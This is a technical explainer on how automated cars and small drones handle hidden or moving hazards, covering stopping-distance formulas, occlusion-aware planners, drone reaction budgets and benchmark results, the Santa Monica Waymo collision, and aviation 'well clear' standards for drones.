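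*v* ≤ √(*a*²*t*² + 2*ad*) − *at*

With some plausible values for the response time and braking, the limits are:

| Driver and road | Response time | Deceleration | Limit if *d* = 5 m | Limit if *d* = 10 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated car, dry road | 0.5 s | 7 m/s² | 5.6 m/s (12 mph) | 8.8 m/s (20 mph) |
| Automated car, wet road | 0.5 s | 4 m/s² | 4.6 m/s (10 mph) | 7.2 m/s (16 mph) |
| Human driver, dry road | 1.5 s | 7 m/s² | 2.9 m/s (7 mph) | 5.3 m/s (12 mph) |

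Misjudging the distance can be serious. An automated car doing 20 mph on a dry road can stop for someone 10 m away. If the person appears at 5 m, the car covers 4.4 m before it starts to brake and hits them at almost 19 mph.

Few people drive at 12 mph past every parked car. On a 200 m street, that would take 18 s longer than driving at 25 mph. The formula is also stricter than necessary when the person has to walk a metre or two to reach the car's path, since the car may stop or get past in that time.

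### The worst case at the edge of view

A cautious planner places imaginary road users, often called phantoms, along the edge of the hidden area. It allows them any speed and direction within the assumed limits, then calculates their reachable sets as it would for people it had detected.

Suppose a hedge hides the part of a side road more than 30 m from a junction, and traffic on that road may travel at 15 m/s. A car hidden just beyond that point could reach the junction in 2 s. If the automated car needs 3 s to cross, its planner cannot let it cross until it has a clear view of 45 m of the side road, so the car has to creep forward to see that far.

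A stationary hidden vehicle can be more dangerous than a fast one. When a car approaches the crest of a hill, the worst case in its own lane is usually a stationary vehicle just beyond the top, because that leaves the car the least room to stop.

### Using what the vehicle has already seen

A planner can become too cautious if it allows for every road user that might be hidden from view, especially if it does not retain what its sensors observed a moment ago. Some planners therefore track where hidden road users could still be. They expand the set of possible positions as time passes and remove any position that the sensors have since found to be empty.

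Suppose a lorry blocks the view of a 20 m stretch of a one-way side road. The vehicle has observed both ends for 5 s, and nothing has gone in or come out. There could still be a car inside, but it cannot have been driving steadily at 15 m/s, because it would have come out within about 1.3 s. If cars there accelerate at no more than 3 m/s², the fastest a hidden car could emerge is about 11 m/s, after starting from rest at the far end. A planner that ignored the past 5 s of observations would have to allow for the full 15 m/s. If a cyclist has gone in and not come out, the planner should keep the cyclist in its memory.

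This reasoning works only if the planner accounts for every way into the hidden area. People can get out of parked cars or come out of buildings, so someone may be between the two ends of a row of cars even if nobody entered at either end.

### Moving or slowing down to see more

A vehicle can also change what it sees. Suppose a car's front-mounted sensor will pass a parked van with 2 m of sideways clearance. Someone is waiting to cross 1 m beyond the far end of the van, 0.3 m in from its outer side. By similar triangles, the sensor first has a line of sight to this person when

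distance to the van's far corner = sideways clearance · (1 m / 0.3 m)

That is 6.7 m from the corner, or 7.7 m from the person's path. If the car moves another metre away from the van, it can detect the person from 11 m. On a dry road, with the values in the table, this raises the safe speed from 17 to 21 mph. However, the extra metre may bring the car closer to oncoming traffic or another row of parked cars.

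Slowing down lets the car get closer to the van, and see more of the hidden strip, before it must decide whether to stop. At 20 mph, it must decide 10 m from the van's far corner. From there, with 2 m of clearance, it can see only 0.2 m into the strip at the point where the person is waiting. At 12 mph, it can wait until it is 5 m away and can see 0.4 m in, which is enough to detect the person.

Roadside sensors and other vehicles could also share what they detect, but Wang and colleagues point out that such data will not be available everywhere a car drives.

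### When the main planner ignores the safety filter

The planner in *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* builds a tree of possible speed plans and calculates what the car would be able to see at each stage. It considers only plans that leave an escape manoeuvre available if somebody emerges from a hidden area, and chooses the one that scores best if nobody does. The car can therefore plan to speed up once the area turns out to be empty, without relying on that outcome.

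The paper compares three versions of this planner in a simple simulation. A car starts at 14 m/s on a single lane, with a target speed of 15 m/s. As it nears a crest, its view shrinks from 50 m to 15 m. It can brake at 5 m/s² and replans every 0.2 s. By the stopping formula, with a delay of 0.2 s, it would need 25.5 m to stop from 15 m/s, so it must slow to about 11 m/s to stop within the 15 m it can see.

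| Version | Empty road | Stationary vehicle beyond the crest |
|---|---|---|
| Considers only visible objects | Stays close to its preferred speed | Cannot stop in time |
| The same planner with a safety filter | Brakes hard after about 2 s, then speeds up sharply | Stops just in time |
| Considers hidden vehicles when planning | Slows down early | Stops in time |

In the second version, a filter checks for hidden vehicles and overrides unsafe plans. The main planner doesn't account for the filter and keeps aiming for 15 m/s, so the filter has to make an emergency intervention even when the road is empty. The planner then accelerates until the filter restricts it again. The paper argues that a safety filter works well only if the main planner accounts for it, because the planner can then slow down gently before the filter has to act.

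The filter prevented the collision, so the argument is mainly about comfort and efficiency. But needless emergency braking can be dangerous when another car is following closely, and the simulation did not include a following car. Accounting for the filter also takes more computing, because the planner must predict the filter's response at many future positions. The paper suggests using the exact filter for the current position and a learned approximation for later ones.

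The test is a useful demonstration, but it covers only one road layout, with perfect sensors and nobody crossing the road. The method's guarantee also applies only to hidden road users who obey the assumed traffic rules, so it might not cover a child who runs out between two cars.

### The chance that someone will emerge

A car can end up driving extremely slowly if it treats every hidden gap as if it contained a running child. It can instead estimate how likely someone is to emerge and keep the total risk below a limit.

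An estimate of the risk from a hidden hazard should depend on context. In January 2026, a Zoox robotaxi hit the door of a parked car as its driver opened it. Zoox said contact was unavoidable. Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving car safety, asks in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* whether a careful driver would have expected the door to open, for instance because the car had just parked or still had someone in it. Such a driver might have slowed down or moved over. Koopman notes that the public does not know whether those cues were present.

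Even very small probabilities matter for a large fleet. If 3,000 cars each pass 100 hidden gaps a day, and someone steps out of one gap in a million just as a car arrives, the fleet will face this about once every three days.

#### A limit on hidden risk

Wang and colleagues developed a controller that limits this risk. It works as follows:

1. Before the drive, simulate many approaches from each combination of position and speed. In each run, the car drives normally until a pedestrian comes into view, then brakes.
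2. Record the share of runs without a collision over the next 10 s. This is the safety probability, Ψ.
3. While driving, look up Ψ for the car's current position and speed. If it is above the required level, 1 − *ε*, drive normally.
4. If it is not, choose the acceleration closest to normal that satisfies a limit on how Ψ changes.

The limit has the same form as a control barrier function, with a probability in place of a clearance:

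(∂Ψ/∂*v*) · *u* + (∂Ψ/∂*p*) · *v* ≥ −*η*(Ψ − (1 − *ε*))

Here *p* is the car's position, *v* its speed and *u* its acceleration. The constant *η* sets how strongly the controller corrects a shortfall.

Suppose the required level is 90% but Ψ is only 85%, and *η* is 0.2 per second. The right side is then 0.01, so Ψ has to rise by one percentage point per second. The car is travelling at 8 m/s and each metre lowers Ψ by 0.5 points, so its motion lowers Ψ by 4 points per second. If slowing by 1 m/s raises Ψ by 5 points, the car must brake at 1 m/s² or more. This calculation is quick because the slow simulations are already done.

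Wang and colleagues tested the controller in the driving simulator CARLA. Pedestrians came out from behind a parked truck at random times and crossed at 1 m/s. They ran each controller 50 times from each of five combinations of starting distance and speed. These are the averages over the five:

| Controller | Runs without a collision | Travel time |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues' controller | 99% | 21.6 s |
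| Brakes whenever there is any hidden risk | 99% | 37.7 s |
| Always stops at the junction | 96% | 29.9 s |
| Plans for worst-case phantom pedestrians | 89% | 33.6 s |
| TransFuser, a learned driving system | 63% | 22.6 s |
| Holds a set speed, brakes for visible pedestrians | 80% | 17.7 s |

The new controller was as safe as the most cautious one and took 43% less time. But the cautious controller was crude, because it applied the same brief braking however small the risk. The planner with phantom pedestrians collided in 11% of runs, which Wang and colleagues attribute to an inaccurate model of how the car moves. So a worst-case method can fail even when its assumptions about pedestrians are correct.

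The comparison also favoured the new controller because its simulations used the same distribution of pedestrian arrival times as the test, which gave it accurate probabilities. On a real street, a controller calibrated on ordinary traffic could drive too fast near a school. Wang and colleagues showed that their controller changes its speed when pedestrians become more or less likely, but it must be given the updated likelihood.

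The permitted risk was 5% or 10% per crossing, far too high for public roads. Fifty runs are too few to verify a much stricter limit, because even if none ended in a collision, the true collision rate could still be about 6%. Ψ also counts every collision equally, regardless of severity. In some runs, the controller sped up after a certain point to clear the crossing sooner, which can make a collision less likely but more severe.

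### The Santa Monica collision

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo travelling at 17 mph in Santa Monica hit a nine-year-old who was crossing between a queuing car and a large SUV. The disagreement over the collision is largely about how much caution a hidden hazard calls for. According to the NTSB, the Waymo had just dropped off a passenger in front of an elementary school at about 8:30 in the morning and turned left. The road was dry and the weather clear. The queue was in the opposite lane, at a stop sign.

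The girl had got out on the side away from the Waymo and came from its left. The car hit her near its right headlight, so she had already crossed most of its width. Afterwards she walked to the kerb.

The first official account described the scene differently. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), issued when the road-safety regulator opened its investigation on 28 January, stated that the child had run out from behind a double-parked SUV, with other double-parked vehicles, other children and a crossing guard nearby. The NTSB, which had video from the school and the car, instead places the SUV in the queue of traffic. The SUV's position affects which warning cues the car could have used. In a queue outside a school at drop-off time, a passenger could get out of any car, so a planner would need to consider the gaps between all of them.

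#### Comparing the car with a human driver

According to Waymo's model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit the girl at about 14 mph, compared with under 6 mph for the car. An impact at 6 mph has less than a fifth of the energy of one at 14 mph. The NTSB has not published a contact speed.

Koopman objects that the model measures only how a driver reacts once the child is visible. It does not assess whether the driver should already have slowed down because of the school. In Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026), he argues that a careful human would have adjusted their driving to the chaos of the drop-off or taken another route.

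A rough calculation shows how much a lower speed might have mattered. If the car took 0.5 s to respond and braked at 7 m/s², Waymo's speeds imply that the girl appeared about 7.4 m ahead. With the same braking, the human in Waymo's model would have responded about 0.3 s later than the car. The other outcomes follow from the stopping formula:

| Driver | Speed before braking | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
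| Waymo car | 17 mph | Contact at 6 mph, upper limit from Waymo |
| Waymo car | 15 mph | Stops about 0.9 m short |
| Attentive human | 17 mph | Contact at 14 mph, from Waymo's model |
| Attentive human | 13 mph | Stops about 0.3 m short |
| Attentive human | 25 mph | Contact at 25 mph, before braking begins |

The calculation treats the girl as already standing in the car's path, so it cannot reconstruct the actual collision. But it suggests that Waymo and Koopman could both be right. The car probably did better than a human would have at the same speed, and a human driving 4 mph slower might have avoided the collision.

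The last row supports a point from Billy Riggs, a University of San Francisco professor who studies autonomous vehicles. In KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*, he said that Waymo's cars keep to the speed limit, unlike many people in school zones, and that the collision would have been much more severe at a higher speed. The fairest comparison therefore depends on whether the cars are judged against a careful driver or a typical one.

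#### The speed limit and the investigations

The limit at the crash site was 25 mph, so 17 mph was legal there, but a 15 mph school zone had ended only about 40 ft (12 m) earlier. According to Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary*, the car had probably been over the limit moments before. That is possible, but the NTSB does not give the car's speed in the school zone. On the assumptions above, the car traveled almost 5 m after leaving the zone before the girl appeared, so it could have sped up from 15 to 17 mph in that distance by accelerating at about 1.3 m/s².

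NHTSA is investigating whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given the school, the time of day and the young pedestrians nearby. It has asked Waymo how its cars identify school zones and how they detect children and groups of children. It also requested video from the 30 seconds before the collision, and the car's planned paths and predictions for other road users. These could show whether the system had allowed for someone emerging from the queue. Waymo's answers do not appear to be public.

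Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser at NHTSA, told Axios that Waymo should release its video, including what the child was doing before she emerged. The NTSB has since described the child's movements, but has not said whether the car's sensors could have detected any sign of her before she reached the gap. Its account, released on 3 March 2026, is preliminary and gives no probable cause. Neither the NTSB nor NHTSA appears to have published a conclusion since.

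## Small drones avoiding moving obstacles

A car can allow for hidden people by slowing down, but flying slowly helps a small drone much less, because a thrown ball can reach it in under a second even when it is hovering. The ball may come from above or below, and it doesn't follow lanes or traffic rules that would help a planner predict its path. Aviation rules cover encounters with crewed aircraft, but not with balls or birds. However, the drone can dodge in three dimensions.

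Weight and energy also limit small drones. Many research drones weigh about 2 kg or less, so their sensors and computers have to be light. A drone with rotors drains its battery even while hovering, so waiting for a gap leaves less energy for the rest of the flight. A fixed-wing drone can't stop in the air, so it has to circle while it waits. At 15 m/s with a 45° bank, it needs clear air about 46 m across.

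### The reaction budget

Suppose a drone detects an object 8 m away, closing at 15 m/s. They will meet in 8/15 = 0.53 s. To avoid the object, the drone has to move 0.5 m sideways. Starting from rest with acceleration *a*, moving a distance *y* takes

*t* = √(2*y*/*a*)

At 10 m/s², that is 0.32 s, which leaves about 0.2 s for the sensors to detect the object, the software to choose a manoeuvre and the motors to respond.

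The motor response includes tilting, because a four-rotor drone (a quadrotor) must tilt to sidestep or brake. An acceleration of 10 m/s² requires a tilt of about 45°, and if the drone takes 0.1 s to reach it, it has used half the remaining time. *Learning High-Speed Flight in the Wild* (2021) added this rotation time to an earlier formula for a drone's highest safe speed.

Mandaokar and Rinner, whose radar drone dodged thrown balls, express the budget as a critical distance:

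critical distance = *R* + *v* · (delay + dodging time)

Here *v* is the closing speed and *R* is the combined radius of the drone and the object. The formula includes *R* because the drone must finish moving before the object comes that close. With *R* = 0.5 m, the drone in the example can afford a delay of 0.18 s. Changing one assumption at a time gives:

| Change to the example | Longest delay before the dodge must start |
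|---|---|
| None | 0.18 s |
| The drone detects the object at 10 m | 0.32 s |
| The drone detects it at 4 m | None: too late |
| The closing speed is 10 m/s | 0.43 s |
| The drone can accelerate at 20 m/s² | 0.28 s |
| The combined radius is 1 m, so the drone has to move 1 m | 0.02 s |

### Event cameras and detection range

Davide Falanga, Suseong Kim and Davide Scaramuzza studied the effect of delay in *How Fast Is Too Fast?* (2019). They considered a drone flying towards a fixed obstacle. As Mandaokar and Rinner restate it, the highest safe speed is

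*v*₍max₎ = range / (delay + 2√(*R*/*a*))

Dodging takes longer here because the drone must also stop its sideways movement at the end. With a range of 2 m, *R* = 0.8 m and *a* = 10 m/s², an ordinary camera with a delay of 26 ms allows a safe speed of 3.38 m/s. An event camera with a delay of 7 ms allows 3.49 m/s, only 3% more, whereas doubling the range would double the speed. Delay matters more for very agile drones. At an acceleration of 200 m/s², the same change of camera would raise the safe speed by about 14%.

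Each pixel of an event camera reports a change in brightness within microseconds, instead of waiting for the next full image. According to the survey *Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments* (2026), such cameras also have less motion blur and can work in low light. In 2020 Falanga, Kevin Kleber and Scaramuzza used one on a drone to dodge moving objects. Their software collected events for 10 ms, then took 3.5 ms to correct for the camera's rotation and group the remaining events into objects. The drone dodged from about 3 m away.

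Mandaokar and Rinner's radar software takes about four times as long to process each frame as the other drone's software, but outdoors their hovering drone started to dodge when the ball was on average 8 to 10 m away. At 14.6 m/s, their highest closing speed, the ball gets about 0.15 m closer during the extra processing time, while the longer range gives the drone more than 5 m of extra distance. The two drones faced different objects in different places, but the difference in distance is large enough to support the conclusion that range matters more than latency.

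Radar also has weaknesses. With the drone fixed in place and the room full of smoke, a tennis ball triggered the dodge command in only 70% of throws, compared with 97% for a basketball. To prevent false alarms from walls and other fixed objects, the software ignores anything moving at less than 1 m/s, which can include people walking slowly. The drone would therefore need another planner for ordinary navigation.

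Some researchers have since combined event-camera data with depth measurements to estimate an object's path in three dimensions. *Learning Event-based Obstacle Avoidance via Differentiable Simulation* (2026) instead trains a network in simulation to turn event data directly into flight commands, because errors in an estimated depth map could lead to wrong commands. The network then flew a real quadrotor past obstacles without further training, including in low light.

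### Scoring 36 directions at once

Once a drone has detected an object, it still has to choose where to go. The *OmniRisk* planner, published in September 2026, moves most of that calculation into training. It works as follows:

1. **Sensing.** A lidar, which measures distances with laser light, scans all around the drone. The software divides the view into a grid of directions. For each cell it records the distance to the nearest surface, whether that surface belongs to a moving object and, if so, the object's velocity in three dimensions.
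2. **Candidates.** The planner considers 36 directions, made up of 12 compass directions at three heights. For each, a neural network proposes an end state suited to the fixed surroundings, and a smooth curve connects it to the drone's current motion.
3. **Risk at one moment.** During training, a simulator gives each moving object a risk field. The field stretches along the object's direction of travel, more so at higher speeds, and counts approaching objects much more than receding ones.
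4. **Risk along a trajectory.** The simulator moves the drone along each candidate and every object along a straight line at constant speed. It adds up the risk at a series of moments, using the positions of both at the same instant. Two paths that cross at different times therefore add little risk.
5. **Learning.** The network learns to predict these totals from the grid. Many of the training scenes are near-collisions, which the simulator creates by choosing a closest approach first and working backwards.
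6. **Flight.** Twenty times a second, one pass through the network scores all 36 candidates. The drone takes the one with the lowest combined cost, including a penalty for switching direction too often.

The risk at one moment is

risk = *φ* · ln(1 + e^*z*)

where *φ* falls from 1 towards 0 with distance from the object. The value of *z* is positive when the drone and the object are moving so that the drone gets deeper into the field, and negative when it is leaving. At the same relative position, *z* = 3 gives a factor of 3.05 and *z* = −3 gives 0.05, so the approaching object counts about 60 times as much.

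The network takes about 20 ms regardless of the number of objects, and the whole planning step takes about 46 ms, excluding the time needed to detect an object and confirm its track. If an object appears just after a cycle has begun, it isn't included in planning until the next cycle, so waiting and planning could take up about half of the 0.2 s reaction budget above.

#### Simulated flights

The *OmniRisk* team compared the planner with FAPP, the faster planner described earlier, and SIMP, which searches for periods when each part of the route is safe. They ran 50 flights for each combination of object count and speed:

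| Moving objects | Speed of objects | SIMP | FAPP | *OmniRisk* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 m/s | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 10 m/s | 0% | 74% | 96% |
| 6 | 2 m/s | 66% | 74% | 96% |
| 6 | 10 m/s | 0% | 8% | 84% |

With one slow object, the choice of planner hardly matters. SIMP failed every flight at 6 m/s or more because it could not find a workable plan. The network had trained on similar simulated encounters, which may have given it an advantage over the other two.

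The team also removed parts of the risk field to see what each contributed:

| Version | Flights in which the drone hit a moving object |
|---|---|
| Full risk field | 4% |
| Field not stretched along the object's path | 18% |
| No forecast of future positions | 28% |
| Approaching and receding objects count equally | 34% |
| No training on the risk from moving objects | 42% |

Without the forecast, collisions were seven times as common. A version that kept the forecast but treated approaching and receding objects alike did even worse. The team attributes this to the drone continuing to dodge objects that had already passed.

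Measured velocities were just as important. When the network received only distances, it succeeded in 62% of head-on encounters but only 22% of crossings. Adding velocities raised these rates to 96% and 92%. An object coming straight at the drone gets nearer in a distance map, whereas a crossing object can look like a thin fixed one until it is too late to dodge.

#### Real flights and the constant-velocity forecast

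The same network then flew a real drone, without retraining, while people threw a tennis ball, a foam basketball and a plush toy at it. At relative speeds of up to 15 m/s, the drone succeeded in 136 of 150 trials indoors and 130 of 150 outdoors. The foam ball caused the most failures. It reflects the lidar's light poorly, so the software was slower to confirm its track and sometimes lost it.

None of these objects could steer, so a constant-velocity forecast suits them, although gravity bends their paths. The planner corrects for gravity over the short delay between measurement and planning, but it then calculates risk as if the objects moved in a straight line. A ball falls 0.3 m below that line in a quarter of a second and 1.2 m in half a second. Because the planner uses new measurements every 50 ms, it can correct most of this error before the ball arrives.

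Another drone could more easily depart from its forecast path. Suppose it crosses the planner's route, flies on for a moment and then turns back. The planner treats it as moving away and assigns it almost no risk until the tracker picks up the new velocity. If the other drone accelerates at 10 m/s², it is 1.25 m from its forecast position after half a second, more than twice the sidestep in the reaction budget. The *OmniRisk* paper acknowledges this delay for objects that slow down or come back, but its real flights included no objects that could do either.

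### Reacting without a forecast

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TransNav*, took nearly the opposite approach. They trained a network only among fixed obstacles and gave it no information about how objects move. The network takes a map of 2,400 distances around the drone and a smooth reference path to the goal, and outputs 30 accelerations covering the next 1.5 s. The drone carries out only the first acceleration and then calculates a new series, up to 100 times a second. At that rate, an object flying at 5 m/s moves only 5 cm between updates.

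They tested it in simulation on a course 25 m long. The moving objects followed curved paths at varying speeds of up to 5 m/s. P2M, one of the planners used for comparison, takes the motion of objects into account, as FAPP does. Each result comes from 20 flights:

| Obstacles | Zhu and colleagues | P2M | FAPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 105 fixed | 100% | 10% | 40% |
| 10 moving, 10 fixed | 80% | 80% | 70% |
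| 20 moving, 20 fixed | 40% | 30% | 15% |
| 25 moving | 35% | 40% | No figure |

A network that had never trained with a moving object did about as well as planners designed for moving obstacles. In the last row, P2M leads by a single flight. However, both competitors also struggled among fixed obstacles, so their results on the mixed courses are weak evidence about the value of a forecast. Success also fell steeply as the number of moving objects rose. Zhu and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to fast objects that left the drone too little time to change its velocity, and an earlier warning would help in those cases.

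Quick calculation doesn't fully explain the network's good results either. EGO-Planner, another method designed for fixed obstacles, planned in about 10 ms, compared with 7 ms for the new network, yet it succeeded in only 5% of flights with ten moving and ten fixed obstacles. When Zhu and colleagues changed their network to produce one acceleration instead of a series, its success rate on that course fell from 80% to 20%. The drone therefore benefits from planning its own motion further ahead, even when it treats everything else as stationary.

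On a real 755 g drone, the network avoided two obstacles moving at up to 2 m/s in nine out of ten flights. It also dodged boxes thrown at it, but the researchers give no success rate for this.

### Finding a way through slow traffic

Slow objects cause a different problem when there are many of them, because the drone can run out of places to go. In *SPOT*, Srivastava, Chackenkulam and colleagues (2026) address this by planning in space and time together. Their planner grows a tree of possible routes from the drone's position. Each point in the tree has an arrival time, and the planner checks whether any object would be there at that time if it kept its present velocity. The route can therefore include a point that is occupied now if it is expected to be free when the drone arrives.

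If the planner finds no route in time, or the drone is hovering somewhere unsafe, a backup planner moves it away from nearby objects to a temporary goal. The drone tries again from there. In simulation, the drone flew at up to 1 m/s among objects moving at up to 0.5 m/s:

| Planner | 10 objects | 20 objects | 30 objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast and backup | 100% | 92% | 80.2% |
| Forecast without backup | 94.2% | 82.4% | 52.2% |
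| Planner for fixed obstacles, at 1 m/s | 52.2% | 42.8% | 10.2% |
| Same planner, at 5 m/s | 100% | 70% | 62.2% |

Srivastava and colleagues report 50 trials for each setting, which cannot produce a figure such as 80.2%. The exact rates are therefore uncertain, but the large differences are still informative. With 30 objects, the backup planner mattered more than any improvement to the forecast could have, because a drone that stops to wait in a crowd is likely to be in an object's path. The safer behaviour took time, with flights averaging 51 s among 30 objects, compared with 19 s among ten.

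The last two rows show that speed can partly replace a forecast. At 5 m/s, the drone flew at least ten times as fast as anything around it, so the scene changed little while it passed through. Once there were 20 objects, however, it failed more often than the slower drone with a forecast and a backup.

#### Making a safety rule flexible

*Robust Integrated Planning and Control for Quadrotors in Dynamic Environments* (Shayan, Izadi and Faieghi, 2026) combines planning and control in one calculation. As the drone flies, the controller repeatedly calculates the best thrust and turning forces for the next 0.8 s. A Kalman filter estimates each object's velocity from noisy measurements, and the controller treats that velocity as constant.

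They compared three ways of keeping the drone clear. A version that only limited its distance from objects hit a moving one in simulation. The second used a control barrier function, which also limits how quickly the drone may use up its clearance. This rule sometimes demanded more than the motors could deliver, and with a moving obstacle the controller ran out of permitted commands after 12.4 s. The third version turned the rule into a cost:

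penalty = 3,000 · e^(−0.4*Φ*)

where *Φ* is negative when a command breaks the rule. The penalty is 55 at *Φ* = 10, 3,000 at *Φ* = 0 and about 22,000 at *Φ* = −5. The controller can always find a command, but it may break the rule if every alternative costs more, so the strict guarantee is lost.

On the real drone, the strict version failed every trial, while the version with the penalty avoided every obstacle, including a swinging box. Motion-capture cameras in the room measured the obstacles' positions, so the experiment did not test the drone's ability to detect them. Shayan and colleagues did not test the penalty without the forecast, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

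A simple forecast of the swinging box's motion can work if the controller updates it often. Suppose the box hangs on a 1.5 m rope and swings 0.5 m to each side. A forecast made at the lowest point, assuming constant velocity, is wrong by about 58 cm after 0.8 s but by only 1 cm after 0.2 s.

### A drone with three range sensors

All these methods depend on detecting the object first. Ranjbar Divkoti and Aguiar (2026), in *Learning-Based Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance for a UAV Using Only Three Range Sensors*, tested how little sensing a drone needs. Their quadrotor measured distance only straight ahead, to the left and to the right. It flew forward at a constant speed and could steer only by turning, to imitate a fixed-wing aircraft.

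The software keeps a small map of the drone's surroundings, in which old readings fade. A network trained by trial and error uses the map to choose how sharply to turn. In the most crowded large simulation, with 16 fixed and 16 moving obstacles, the drone reached its goal in 79% of flights with the map and 62% without it. When it also weaved from side to side, so that its sensors swept a wider area, the rate rose to 83%.

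Weaving used only about 1% more energy in simulation. On the real drone, the battery voltage fell over a range 1.8 times as wide as in straight flight. Voltage does not directly measure energy, but weaving may use more energy than the simulation suggests.

The real drone avoided a swinging obstacle in all three flights described. In one of three flights among four fixed obstacles, it hit one that was in a blind area between a sensor's narrow beam and the outer edge of the propellers. Ranjbar Divkoti and Aguiar write in their abstract that there were no collisions, but they describe this one in their results. The drone was not weaving at the time. In a similar flight with a slightly different goal, it turned more sharply, so a side sensor detected the same obstacle and the drone avoided it. A better forecast or a faster response would not have prevented the collision, because the sensors had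 not detected the obstacle.

### When a forecast is worth having

The critical distance gives a rough test of when fast reactions are enough. Suppose a controller treats every object as stationary and starts to dodge when one comes within 1.5 m. With a combined radius of 0.5 m, a delay of 0.1 s and a dodging time of 0.32 s, it can avoid objects closing at up to about 2.4 m/s. The limit is lower for a drone that dodges more slowly. A drone with a top speed of 1 m/s needs at least half a second to move 0.5 m, which may help explain why the planner for fixed obstacles did so badly at that speed.

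To dodge an object closing at 10 m/s, the same controller would have to react when the object is 4.7 m away. A drone that kept that far from everything could not fly through a doorway. If the controller knows the object's velocity, it can react early to an object on a collision course and still let the drone fly close to walls. Mandaokar and Rinner's drone makes this distinction by predicting how close a ball will come. In eight outdoor flights, people threw balls that passed at least 1 m away or moved away from the drone, and it ignored them.

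A quadrotor among fast objects gains most from a forecast of about half a second that it renews with every measurement, because forecast errors can grow quickly. If an object can accelerate at 10 m/s², a constant-velocity forecast may be wrong by 0.9 m after 0.42 s, the time needed to react and dodge, and by 11 m after 1.5 s. A longer forecast is useful mainly when objects move slowly and steadily, as in Srivastava and colleagues' simulations, where the drone has to find a route through the obstacles.

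A fixed-wing drone flying at 15 m/s with a 45° bank takes about 2.4 s to make a quarter turn, so its planner has to predict the motion of obstacles at least that far ahead, even though the prediction may be poor by then.

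## Keeping drones clear of other aircraft

Half a metre is enough clearance when a drone dodges a thrown ball, but passing that close to a helicopter puts lives at risk. Aviation therefore keeps aircraft hundreds of metres apart, and pilots have to act on a predicted encounter long before they would need to dodge. *Method to Characterize Potential UAS Encounters Using Open Source Data* (2019) describes collision avoidance as the third and last layer of protection, used when flight planning and ordinary separation have failed.

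US rules require a pilot to give way to an aircraft with the right of way, and not to pass over, under or ahead of it "unless well clear". According to *Estimating See and Be Seen Performance with an Airborne Visual Acquisition Model* (2023), a pilot has failed to yield if the aircraft with the right of way has to manoeuvre at all, even if the two do not collide.

A pilot on board judges by eye whether the aircraft is "well clear" of others. On a drone, a detect-and-avoid system of sensors and software replaces the pilot's lookout. Such a system needs a numerical definition of "well clear", as Hardy, Jack and Hoffler explain in *Sensitivity Analysis of Detect and Avoid Well Clear Parameter Variations*.

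### Well clear and tau

RTCA, a US organisation that develops aviation standards, published a definition for larger drones in its standard DO-365. Two aircraft are no longer well clear if all of these are true:

- their modified tau, a measure of the time left, is 35 s or less;
- at their present speeds and directions, they would pass within 4,000 ft (1,219 m) of each other horizontally;
- their heights differ by 450 ft (137 m) or less.

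Plain tau is aviation's name for time to collision, the distance divided by the closing speed. It works badly when aircraft close slowly. Two aircraft flying in almost the same direction, 1,300 m apart and closing at 5 m/s, have a tau of 260 s, although a turn by either pilot could bring them together much sooner. Modified tau corrects for this by including a fixed distance *D*, which is 4,000 ft in the standard:

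modified tau = (*r*² − *D*²) / (*r* · closing speed)

where *r* is the horizontal distance between the aircraft. For the same pair it is 31 s, so the time condition is already met. It reaches zero at 4,000 ft however slowly they are closing, and within that distance the condition always holds. When the aircraft are far apart, *D* makes little difference. At 10 km and 80 m/s, plain tau is 125 s and modified tau is 123 s.

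The definition of "well clear" uses a forecast of the horizontal distance between aircraft, but only their current height difference. A helicopter 500 ft above a drone therefore still counts as well clear even if it is descending towards the drone.

According to RTCA, members of the committee that wrote DO-365 questioned whether the definition was usable and whether equipment without an explicit collision avoidance function would be safe enough. They also had no formal safety analysis to guide them. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, set up a panel to examine the risks while they were still writing the standard.

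### A helicopter almost 3 km away

Suppose a drone flying at 20 m/s and a helicopter flying at 60 m/s approach each other head-on at the same height. They close at 80 m/s, so they are 2.8 km apart 35 s before they would collide. At that distance, a helicopter with a 10 m rotor appears about as wide as a 2.5 mm mark at arm's length. On a collision course it also hardly moves across the view, so a person could easily miss it. By then the drone has broken the rule, because modified tau falls to 35 s at 3.3 km.

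To stay well clear, the drone has to turn even earlier. The table assumes a 90° turn at 3° per second, the minimum rate that DO-365 requires. The first two rows come from the alerts that accompanied the first version of the standard.

| Event | Distance apart | Time to contact |
|---|---|---|
| Alert: agree a manoeuvre with air traffic control | 7.7 km | 96 s |
| Alert: manoeuvre now | 5.3 km | 66 s |
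| Last moment to start the turn | 4.9 km | 61 s |
| No longer well clear | 3.3 km | 41 s |

The second alert leaves a remote pilot less than 5 s to respond. *Intent-Aware MPC for Aircraft Detect-and-Avoid with Response Delay* (Bahari Kordabad, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) uses 4 s for a quick response and 12 s for a slow one, which may include a conversation with an air traffic controller. A pilot who needs 12 s would have to act on the first alert.

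A slow drone needs more warning because it takes a long time to move sideways. Hardy and colleagues simulated drones meeting an aircraft flying at 170 knots (87 m/s). Even at the most favourable drone speed, 59 knots, the drone had to start turning when the aircraft was 6.3 km away. Its sensors would have to detect the aircraft at an even greater distance.

#### How large the limits should be

Smaller limits would make the sensors lighter and cheaper, but each violation would be more dangerous. NASA's *Evaluation of Non-Cooperative DWC with Open-Loop and Closed Loop Simulations* (2019) compared four possible definitions for encounters with aircraft that do not broadcast their position. All four kept the vertical limit of 450 ft. The last column gives the share of violations that would become a near mid-air collision if nobody took action. A near mid-air collision means passing within 500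 ft horizontally and 100 ft vertically.

| Horizontal limit | Modified tau | Distance at which the drone must start to manoeuvre | Violations that become near collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 ft | 15 s | 3.0 km | 6.9% |
| 2,000 ft | 15 s | 3.3 km | 5% |
| 2,200 ft | 0 s | 3.5 km | 5% |
| 2,500 ft | 25 s | 4.3 km | 3.7% |

A well-clear limit therefore also limits risk. The third definition has no time allowance, but its slightly larger distance gives the same risk as the second.

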